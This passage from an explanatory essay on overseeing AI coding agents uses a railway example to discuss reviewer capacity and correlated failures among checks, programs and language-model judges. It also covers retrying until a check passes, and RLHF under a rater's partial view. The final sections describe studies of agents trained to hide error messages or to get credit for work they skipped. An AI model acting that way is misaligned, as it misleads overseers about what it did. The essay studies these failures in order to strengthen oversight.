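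Whether checking is easier than doing also depends on how much work there is to check. OpenAI's audit of 138 problems took at least 828 separate reviews to find out whether some existing tests were fair. At half an hour each, these would take one engineer more than ten weeks of full-time work. An agent can produce 138 changes in far less time.

Suppose the railway's engineer has six hours a day for reviews, and one in five of the agents' changes has a fault. A careful review takes an hour and finds every fault, while a quick one takes ten minutes and finds half. Neither rejects good work, and no change goes live without a review.

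| Kind of review | Changes reviewed per day | Good changes released | Faulty changes released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Quick | 36 | 28.8 | 3.6 |

Quick reviews release 24 more good changes but also 3.6 more faults. They are the better choice if the harm from one fault is less than the benefit of about seven good changes. That is easily true for changes to the wording of a help page, but probably not for a payment service. If it isn't, the engineer should accept that most of what the agents produce will wait. More agents won't help her, because the six hours are the limit.

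She could have a model review the changes first. A reviewer like those in TeamBench would remove about half of the faulty changes and less than a fifth of the good ones, so a larger share of the changes left for her would be good. This assumes that she reviews them as carefully as before, and that she and the model don't miss the same faults. If she relaxes because the model has approved them, she may lose more than she gained.

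### Which work is easier to check than to do

The evidence favours Wei for work with an exact requirement and complete evidence, such as Lean proofs and drivers' rosters. The network study is a less tidy example. Before each task, the researchers listed the observations that would show success, such as two routers each reporting a connection to the other. Their system collected those observations after the change and reached the same verdict as a separate evaluator on all 45 changes, 32 of which had worked. Checking was easy and accurate once somebody had written the list and the system could inspect the routers. Without access to the routers it was useless, and a baseline that saw only the record of the commands rejected all 45 changes.

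For ordinary software, the asymmetry between checking and doing is weaker than Wei's website example suggests. Running a test takes seconds, while writing the program may take days. But tests that experts wrote and other experts screened were still wrong on at least a sixth of the tasks in one leading benchmark, and the most carefully written ones let incomplete work through on a third. Reducing these error rates took years of further work, which is part of the effort of checking even though it isn't repeated each time someone runs the tests.

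Whether a check is worth the effort of making it reliable depends on how often it will be used. A benchmark's tests are run on thousands of attempts by every new model, so weeks of auditing add little work per attempt. The program that checks the drivers' roster runs every week, so the effort of writing it is also spread over many uses. But if an agent makes a single change to a program nobody will touch again, the check for that change is used only once, and writing a good one could take longer than making the change.

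Wentworth's position is strongest when the overseer wants to know that nothing is wrong, for example that no passenger will ever be overcharged or that a program has no security holes. It is also strong when she can't fully state the work's purpose. A reader of his essay objects that a purchase only has to improve the buyer's life, so a flaw that takes a long investigation to find may not matter much. This objection is reasonable for water bottles, where a hidden flaw is a minor inconvenience, but weak for an agent's change to a payment service, where a single missed flaw can do more harm than the change does good.

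In the railway's case, whether checking was easier than doing the repair depends on whether the engineer already knew what to test. A test that buys two identical tickets twenty seconds apart takes a few minutes to write, and it will check every later change to the service for the same fault. But working out that she needed this test could have taken the engineer longer than fixing the double charge herself.

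## Whether the checks fail together

Suppose the engineer hadn't thought of the test with two tickets and had asked three AI reviewers about the change instead. If each reviewer misses one faulty change in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss about one faulty change in a thousand. But if none of them thinks of a passenger who buys a second ticket for a friend, their three acceptances give her little more evidence than one would. This is a common-mode failure, in which several checks, or an agent and its checks, go wrong on the same case for a shared reason. Several early experiments found shared faults in programs that people had written separately, and two researchers then designed an experiment to test whether such programs fail independently.

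### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Chen and Avizienis, who proposed N-version programming, conjectured that independent teams would rarely put the same fault into their programs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested a precise form of this conjecture, that the programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

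The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. Even independent programs sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so Knight and Leveson calculated how often that should happen from each program's own failure rate:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀ is the chance that no program fails on an input, which is the product of all the success rates, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. If the programs failed independently, the published failure rates would give about 126 coincidences in a million inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though the gap would satisfy a far stricter test. At least three programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed on two of them.

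Programs written by students at different universities also failed together, so the shared failures can't be explained only by habits learned in one classroom. A program from Irvine failed on all 323 inputs that a program from Virginia failed on. By chance, fewer than one shared failure would be expected.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

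Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the programmers had worked too casually and tested too little. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, had also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson doubted that more testing would help much, because people who write tests are likely to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. The railway's agent wrote both the one-minute rule and the tests for it, and overlooked the same case in both.

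Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson report that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about 1, so assuming independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of about 40. Knight and Leveson tested versions of only one short program, however, and warned that the result might not extend to others.

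### Why separate developers fail on the same inputs

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an explanation in 1985 that doesn't require anyone to copy or communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. If two teams work independently, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

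where E stands for the average over inputs and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty varies between them. The independence assumption gives only the term (E[θ])². A variance can't be negative, so separately written programs fail together at least as often as that assumption predicts. They match it only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to checks, with θ(x) as the probability that a check misses a particular error x. Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of errors on average. One error in ten is hard to notice, and a check misses 90% of those but only about 1.1% of the rest. (The average is still 10%, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.011 is about 0.1.) For any given error, the three checks err independently. All three then miss together with probability

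0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.011³ ≈ 7.3%

The table compares this case with one in which all errors are equally hard to notice.

| Event | All errors equally hard | One error in ten much harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One check misses an error | 10% | 10% |
| Two checks both miss it | 1% | 8.1% |
| Three checks all miss it | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| At least two of three miss it | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| At least five of nine miss it | 0.09% | 10.0% |

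Majority voting becomes almost useless in the last column. Each check is more likely to be wrong than right on a hard error, so adding checks makes the majority more likely to be wrong, the reverse of Condorcet's result about juries. Requiring every check to accept still catches more errors as checks are added, but the improvement is slow, and 3.5% of errors would get past all of them even with ten checks.

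In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, 2,000 of them incorrect, an overseer who accepts whatever all three checks accept would now let through 146 incorrect outputs instead of 2. Sending disputed outputs to a reviewer wouldn't catch these 146, because the checks agree on them. The overseer couldn't detect the problem from each check's own error rate either, since it is 10% in both columns.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

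In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the radar specification to 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They asked each model for one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Ron and colleagues ran these 48 programs on a million inputs, as in the original experiment.

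Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, while independence predicts 115. One program failed 10,469 times, so it would often overlap with others by chance, and it accounts for about three quarters of the predicted 115. This helps explain why the ratio of observed to predicted failures is 3.7 here, compared with ten for the students' programs. Among the 17 Rust programs, Ron and colleagues found 419 coincident failures, while independence predicts 5.

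Most of the overlap came from the part of the program that decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all three, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty program reports that they don't. The two circles are the same for a triangle whose angles are all under 90 degrees, so a program with this mistake can pass 200 random tests.

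Changing the agent, the model or the language didn't remove this mistake. The published counts of matching pairs imply that 16 of the 21 faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and those 16 include programs in all three languages and from more than one agent system. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. "Hard" describes the circle mistake better, since the requirement that the points fit inside a circle is clear. They also found a real ambiguity in a condition about angles, which programs could implement in two ways that give different results in borderline cases.

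They also formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful.

The averages make voting look better than it was against shared mistakes. One program with 10,469 failures greatly raises the average for single programs, which would be about 173 without it. Voting removes an outlier like this well, because the other two programs outvote it, but it helped much less with the circle mistake. Whenever two programs in a group had made that mistake, the group failed on the same 419 inputs, and nearly every group that failed at all failed on those inputs. An overseer might have gained more by choosing her agent well, because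 none of the 11 accepted programs from Codex failed.

A single specification can't show how common such mistakes are. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues therefore tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three kinds of prompt. They calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if failures were independent, and what share of that improvement it actually achieved. If the expected gain were 10 percentage points and the actual gain were 4.3, the share would be 0.43.

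That was in fact the average share of the possible gain for groups of three. Groups of five did hardly better, at 0.44. Reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Voting among three programs achieved 0.27 of the possible gain when they all came from one model, and 0.44 when they came from a mix of models. Mixing languages raised the share from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44. Even the most reliable pairing of two models, at 0.97, did slightly worse than the best model alone, at 0.98.

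Part of the missing gain probably comes from some tests being harder than others, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. The calculation treats all tests of a given problem as equally hard, so it would produce a shortfall even for human teams with nothing in common. The experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall is specific to language models.

Programs may also fail on different inputs for the same reason. In one contest problem, 34 faulty programs failed 16 different combinations of tests, but when Nogueira and colleagues read the code, they found that most contained the same mistake. The task was to decide which values on a grid were connected, and the programs used totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of the values' positions. Counting shared failures on a limited set of tests can therefore understate how much the programs have in common.

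### Wrong answers that language models share

A reviewer gives a verdict instead of writing a program, so an overseer also needs to know how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Two 2025 studies measured this on multiple-choice questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. Counting agreement on all questions would be misleading, since two good models will agree on most of them just because both are right. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models, each question has three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, errors matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they were random.

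Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

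Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that uses all the questions and the probability each model gives to each option:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models would choose the same option. Expected agreement is what their accuracies alone would produce if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means perfect agreement.

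Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, as measured by κ. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and differences in architecture didn't seem to prevent it.

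Shared training need not explain all of this agreement. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, including people, which would make errors match more often than random ones. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce agreement, because good models will agree on the true answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error. Questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors than of a poor one's, so they could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy. They matter less for the difference between models from the same company and models from different ones.

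When a judge shares errors with the model it grades, its verdicts are distorted. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and graded other models against its answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate ones. Scores were often most inflated for models from the judge's own company.

Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge written answers from 39 others without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for how accurate the judged models were. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% from a Llama model, though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. As the paper points out, this is a correlation,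 and the study didn't make a model less similar to see whether its scores changed. It is still a reason for the railway not to have the agent's own model review the change, and to be cautious about using a close relative of that model.

In programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models' failures were less similar to other models' failures than weak models' were, which fits poorly with the rise in shared errors. The least similar pair included one of the strongest models, and voting between the two models' programs achieved 0.59 of the possible gain. Reading the code suggested that this was because weak models make the same simple mistakes, such as using a slow method that runs out of time, and strong models avoid them. But programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

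The two results can both be true, because choosing the same wrong option on an exam question is different from failing the same test of a program. The programming study also covered only 12 models, and newer models have overtaken those in all three studies. An overseer shouldn't assume that better models will share more or fewer errors on her tasks. She can measure how often models make the same errors by testing them on old cases whose answers she knows.

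### Reviewers who read the same record

Even very different reviewers make the same mistake if they read the same false record. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates this cause from similarity between models. A commit gate checks an agent's action, such as a change to a database or to someone's access rights, just before it takes effect. Suppose an agent needs approval to change a database, but someone has just revoked that approval. Two reviewers who read copies of the same outdated record will both still see the approval.

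In the experiment, two small language models reviewed proposed actions in simulated data systems. An action went ahead only if both votes were in favour. The same model always cast the first vote, using a record from the same source as the agent's own information. The second vote came from either model, based on either the same record or an independent copy. The table shows the share of unsafe actions approved in both votes.

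| Who casts the second vote | Reads the same source | Reads an independent source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| A different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced the rate by 40.9 points, and changing the model reduced it by 11.3. The difference was greatest when the shared record was out of date. In that case, two different models approved 81.7% of the unsafe actions if both read it, but 7.3% if one read the independent copy. The independent copy helped much less when every source was out of date, and the rate was still 41.4%.

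Zheng and colleagues also replaced the language models with simple programs designed to make independent errors. The false acceptance rate was still 65.9% with a shared source, compared with 22.8% with an independent one. More varied reviewers would not have fixed this problem, because the error was in the source they read.

These figures depend on how often Zheng and colleagues made the sources go wrong, and the reviewing models had only about 4 billion parameters. An independent source also helps little if the reviewing model can't interpret it. On questions about financial documents, one model rejected every answer. The other approved 20% of the unsafe answers with the correct, independent table and 17% with the corrupted one.

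More variety also led the gate to reject more good work. With an independent source for the second vote, using a different model instead of repeating the first one reduced unsafe actions from 14.7% to 10.1% of all cases. But the share of cases the gate handled safely without human help fell from 45.3% to 27.5%, mainly because the second model rejected so much.

Checks can also fail together because they all finish before the action takes place. In a further test, Zheng and colleagues ran the gates against a real database, and in some runs another program changed the data after the reviewers had finished but before the action. Every gate that relied only on reviewers, including the one with an independent source, then let through the same twelve unsafe actions. A rule inside the database that tested all the conditions in the same step as the action allowed no unsafe action in 216 runs. This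 works only for conditions that someone can write as an exact rule.

### A panel that agrees on its own mistake

Agreement is most clearly different from correctness when a panel works well on one kind of case and badly on another. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models to sort rules by whether a program could check them. A program can check that a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgment. An overseer who uses a program to check the second kind of rule may get a meaningless pass.

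Rhodes kept only the rules that all four models marked as checkable by a program. On 231 requirements from the European Union's AI Act and American financial guidance, the panel was right about 97% of the rules it kept. The models classified the requirements very differently. GPT-4o marked 41 as checkable, while Llama 3.1 marked 145, so when one model wrongly accepted a rule, at least one other usually rejected it.

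On 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit, the panel's precision fell to 83%, or 7 mistakes among 41 rules. A program could check about two thirds of the rules in both sets, so a different mix doesn't explain the fall. All four models made mistakes in the same direction. Rhodes suggests the wording misled them. A rule that mentions a field called "customer_consent_logged" looks like one a program can check, but the agent itself fills in that field, and deciding whether the customer really consented may take judgment. GPT-4o, the most cautious model on the regulations, made this mistake most often. Requiring all four models to agree was no more precise than requiring three.

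An overseer might try to catch such mistakes with another judge. Rhodes tested this on rules from the AI Act. A model wrote a program to check each rule, and Rhodes accepted the program if its verdicts matched those of a reference model on a set of cases. The accepted programs usually matched the reference model on new cases too, but this didn't show that the rules were suitable for a program. Among rules where the reference model's verdict varied from case to case, 67% of the accepted rules were suitable, compared with 62% of all such rules, a difference that could easily be chance. A program that copies the judge's verdicts also copies any blind spot the judge shares with the panel.

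Rhodes proposes an alternative that doesn't rely on another opinion. It accepts a program only if most of the information the program reads comes from records the agent can't write, if changing that information can change the verdict, and if rewording the record leaves the verdict the same. This test rejected five of the panel's seven mistakes. It also rejected many good programs, so 85% of the 20 it accepted were suitable, hardly better than the panel's 83%.

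The evidence for the shared blind spot is thin. Rhodes is the only author and works for a company in this field, a language model supplied the labels for the regulations, and the credit rules come from one agent. Of the 24 credit rules that counted as needing judgment, 20 had a mixed label, meaning a program could partly check them. If those 20 had counted as checkable, the panel would have made fewer mistakes. The problem doesn't depend on the exact figures, because a unanimous verdict looks the same whether the models are all right or all wrong.

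### Different causes need different remedies

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in 1989 to programs that come from different development methods. If A and B are two kinds of check, each with its own pattern of difficulty, then

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same errors are hard for both kinds of check to catch, zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if one kind tends to catch what the other misses. Two checks of different kinds can therefore be less likely to both miss an error than if they failed independently, which is never true of two checks of the same kind.

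The example with the hard tenth of errors shows how much this helps. With three checks of the same kind, all three miss 7.3% of errors. If the overseer replaces one of them with a check that also misses 10% of errors but is equally likely to miss any error, all three miss only 0.8%. Even a replacement that misses 30% of errors would lower the 7.3% to 2.4%. A much less accurate check can therefore be the better addition, provided that it doesn't tend to fail on the same cases.

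What counts as a different kind of check depends on what the existing ones share. The table applies this to the railway.

| What the checks share | How the railway's checks could fail together | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The specification | Every reviewer works from a request that says "no second identical charge within a minute" | Requirements from people who didn't write the request, such as ticket-office staff |
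| A case that is hard to think of | Nobody tests two identical purchases | A check that needs no one to think of it, such as replaying real purchases |
| Training data or model family | Several models consider the one-minute rule a sensible solution | A model from another developer, or better, a person or a program |
| The source of evidence | Every reviewer reads the payment service's own log | The bank's records |
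| The moment of checking | A second request arrives after every check has finished | A rule in the database that applies as it records the charge |

Specifications are the hardest of these to vary. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which two groups wrote separate formal specifications and compared them before anyone wrote a program. In another project, Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in different languages, but one person wrote them all, so the same misunderstanding could appear in all three. Asking an AI agent to reword the request would have the same weakness, because it would change the text without adding anyone who knows what passengers expect.

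The available remedies for shared training data are only partial. Models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and models from more than one company made the circle mistake. In the contest problems, mixing models achieved less than half of the possible gain. Using different prompts is cheaper but helped even less. A program that compares a day's charges with the tickets issued has no training data, but it can find only the kind of fault its author wrote it to find.

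Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers create diversity deliberately, by studying how components fail together and changing the design to prevent it. The railway's engineer could do the same with old faults by recording which checks missed each one and asking why. If three reviewers missed the same fault because they had all read the agent's summary, a fourth should get the code and the bank's records without the summary.

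She also has to look for connections between checks that seem different. Replaying last week's purchases and comparing last week's charges with tickets both use the same week of data. If no passenger bought two identical tickets within a minute that week, both checks will pass.

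## What happens when work is selected or trained to pass the checks

Suppose the railway's checks reject the agent's first change, and the engineer keeps asking for another until the tenth attempt passes. She should trust this change less than others that have passed, because nine failures suggest that the agent finds the task hard. On a hard task, more of the attempts that pass are faulty, even if the checks still accept 5% of faulty work, as they did with old changes. If the agent's developer trained it on the verdicts of similar checks, it may also have learned to make mistakes that such checks miss.

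When the engineer selects work that passes the checks, the agent doesn't change. If its attempts are independent, the checks accept the same share of faulty attempts as before, but each new attempt is another chance to accept a faulty one. If the developer instead trains the agent to pass the checks, its mistakes can change, so the false acceptance rate that the engineer measured on old work may no longer apply.

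### Trying again until a check accepts

As before, p is the chance that an attempt is correct, r is the false rejection rate and a is the false acceptance rate. The check accepts an attempt with probability

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

If the overseer takes the first attempt that passes and gives up after N attempts, she gets a correct answer with probability

[p(1 − r) / s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The first factor is the share of accepted work that is correct, which Bayes' rule gave earlier for a single attempt. It doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to attempts from several models. The table applies the formula to a check that never rejects correct work and accepts 5% of wrong work.

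| Attempts allowed | Agent right 1 time in 10: correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Agent right 1 time in 100: correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 4% | 22% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 12% | 59% |
| 100 | 69% | 31% | 17% | 83% |

In every row, 69% of accepted answers are correct if the agent is right one time in ten, and 17% if it is right one time in a hundred. More attempts only make the overseer more likely to get an answer. On the harder task, a single attempt usually produces no accepted answer, and she knows she has none. After 100 attempts she almost always has one, but it is wrong five times out of six.

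*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking the same answer again from asking for a new one. If the check accepted 5% of wrong answers because of random errors, a majority vote of three independent checks on each answer would accept only 0.7% of them. On the easier task, 94% of accepted answers would then be correct instead of 69%. But a test suite usually gives the same verdict on the same answer each time, and so do many judge models. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

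Asking such judges again can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and a judge accepts each correct answer 90% of the time. A third of the wrong answers are deceptive, and the judge accepts each of these 80% of the time. It never accepts the other wrong answers. After one verdict per answer, 77% of the accepted answers are correct. A majority vote over many verdicts accepts all the correct answers but also all the deceptive ones, so the share falls to 75%. Iyengar shows that this happens whenever voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. The judges met that condition on the mathematics problems but not on the science questions of GPQA.

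### When some tasks are harder than others

Suppose half of the tasks the railway gives an agent are harder than the rest. The agent gets the easier ones right 50% of the time and the harder ones 1% of the time. The check again accepts all correct work and 5% of wrong work. A correct change earns the railway one point, a faulty change that goes live loses it four points, and a task with no accepted change scores zero.

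| Attempts allowed per task | Accepted work that is correct | Points per 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87% | +10.6 |
| 2 | 85% | +11.3 |
| 5 | 79% | −4.6 |
| 100 | 56% | −119.5 |

The agent solves most of the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where most of the accepted work is wrong. The best limit is two attempts, even if attempts cost nothing. With a limit of five or more, the railway would do better without the agent. The engineer should also record how many attempts each change took, because a change that passes on the first attempt has an 87% chance of being correct, while one that passes on the tenth has an 18% chance.

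In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in real programs. They took two sets of short programming tasks, used the original tests as the check, and treated a much larger set of hidden tests as ground truth. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but still passed the original tests, because they contained only whole numbers.

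Stroebl and colleagues sampled at least 200 programs for each task in one set and applied a penalty for each faulty program that passed the checks. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. The share of wrong answers rose steeply with more attempts for one Llama model but slowly for some older models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

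A weak model can't match a strong one by trying again if the share of its passing programs that are correct is lower than the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. In these experiments, several models could not match GPT-4o for this reason, even with unlimited attempts. Weak original tests on some of the tasks caused much of this gap. The check never rejected a correct program, and people had written its tests, so the results could differ for tests that agents write.

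### Replies to the limit on repeated attempts

Iyengar accepts the ceiling but shows that it hardly matters when the agent makes only a few attempts. If the check never rejects correct work, using it instead of a perfect check lowers the chance of getting a correct answer by at most the false acceptance rate times the number of attempts. When the agent is right one time in ten, five attempts give a correct answer 41% of the time with a perfect check and 37% with the check in the first table. With 100 attempts, the figures are 100% and 69%.

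Repeated attempts can also help less than expected because they fail on the same tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Iyengar's method uses a small sample of tasks with known answers to estimate how hard the tasks are and how often the check is wrong. It then chooses the number of attempts, the models and the number of verdicts. On new tasks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, fell short by at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

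Others try to raise the ceiling with better checks. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 69% to 96% on the easier task, and from 17% to 67% on the harder one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues made this kind of improvement with a weighted panel of verifiers, which chose much better among the same 100 answers than a plain average did.

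The overseer can't assume that a false acceptance rate she measured with one agent applies to another, even if neither agent was trained against her checks. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that checks accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when the programs came from more capable models. This is compatible with the weak models' poor results above, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes. A larger share of its passing programs can therefore be correct, even though its remaining mistakes are harder to catch. For checks that give a score, Iyengar attributes the higher false acceptance rate to where the overseer sets the threshold.

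Some systems submit the attempt with the highest score instead of the first one that passes. With more attempts, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, so the result depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are correct. If a flaw in the scoring gives a few wrong answers top marks, more attempts make it more likely that one of them wins. A scoring system's average accuracy on ordinary work gives little information about this risk.

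### Training on what a rater can see

Developers also use repeated attempts and imperfect checks to produce training data, as *FUSE* (2026) notes. If they trained the next model on the accepted answers from the easier task above, 31% of its training answers would be wrong. In reinforcement learning, the check's verdict serves as a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. When the reward comes from people's judgments, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

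Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what this training produces if the rater sees only part of what happened. The rater forms a belief about the rest and judges the work by the value she expects it to have. Ordinary RLHF treats her judgment as if she had seen everything, so it trains the agent to do what looks best to her. For any run, her errors are

overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

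underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

Lang and colleagues compare the trained agent with the agent that would serve her best, and define two ways in which it can go wrong:

- **Deceptive inflation:** its work looks better to her than the best agent's work would, and she overestimates it by more on average.
- **Overjustification:** she underestimates its work by less on average, but the work is worth less to her.

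They prove that at least one of these must occur if training settles on behaviour that looks best to the rater but isn't, and the behaviour that is best looks worse. The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the rater sees. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

In one example, an agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and then tries to install the library NumPy, worth another 5. Installing NumPy succeeds half the time. A failure loses 1 point and always appears in the log. A success leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which subtracts 1 point because the rater dislikes reading it. The agent can also skip NumPy, which leaves no message either. Attempting both installations without the long log is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 3 points on average.

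When the log doesn't mention NumPy, a trusting rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent installed it, and a sceptical one thinks there is a 10% chance.

| What the agent does about NumPy | True value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a sceptical rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installs it quietly | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Installs it with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips it | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

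With the trusting rater, training produces an agent that doesn't install NumPy but gets credit for installing it, which is deceptive inflation. With the sceptical rater, training produces an agent that shows her a log she would rather not read, since without the log she wouldn't believe it had done the work. This is overjustification. The engineer could cause the same problem by approving only changes that come with forty pages of test output.

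The definition of overjustification is rather broad. It also covers skipping the NumPy installation when the rater is trusting, which few people would call an excess of justification. Skipping meets the definition because she slightly underestimates a quiet installation that succeeds, but never underestimates a skipped one.

In another example, the agent can hide the error message from a failed installation. If the installation is worth attempting and the penalty is the one Lang and colleagues use in their simulations, training favours hiding the message unless a rater who sees no message puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

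The trusting rater believes that 90% of silent logs come from an installation, which might be accurate for an agent that usually installs NumPy. After training, none do, but her belief stays the same. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, because her judgments would then be right on average. In practice, she would have to revise her beliefs as quickly as training changed the agent.

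### Giving credit for what the rater believed

A developer who knows what a rater believes can take that belief into account when interpreting the rater's feedback. In an earlier simulation, an AI system had to grasp a ball with a robot hand, and people judged it from a video. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating that approval as approval of what people thought they saw. Training would then reward grasping the ball instead of holding a hand in front of it.

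The earlier paper tested a simple version of this idea in four small simulations of the installation examples. Ordinary RLHF never produced the best behaviour. Training with a correct model of the rater's beliefs produced it in three cases, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of these to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The feedback therefore showed only the average value of the two behaviours, so the trained agent still hid errors.

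Lang and colleagues also prove that if no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. But nobody can list the probability a person assigns to every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a judgment about a limited number of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. They suggest approximating these features with a large AI model's internal representations, which would require translating those representations into human terms (the problem of eliciting latent knowledge). Their work includes no experiments.

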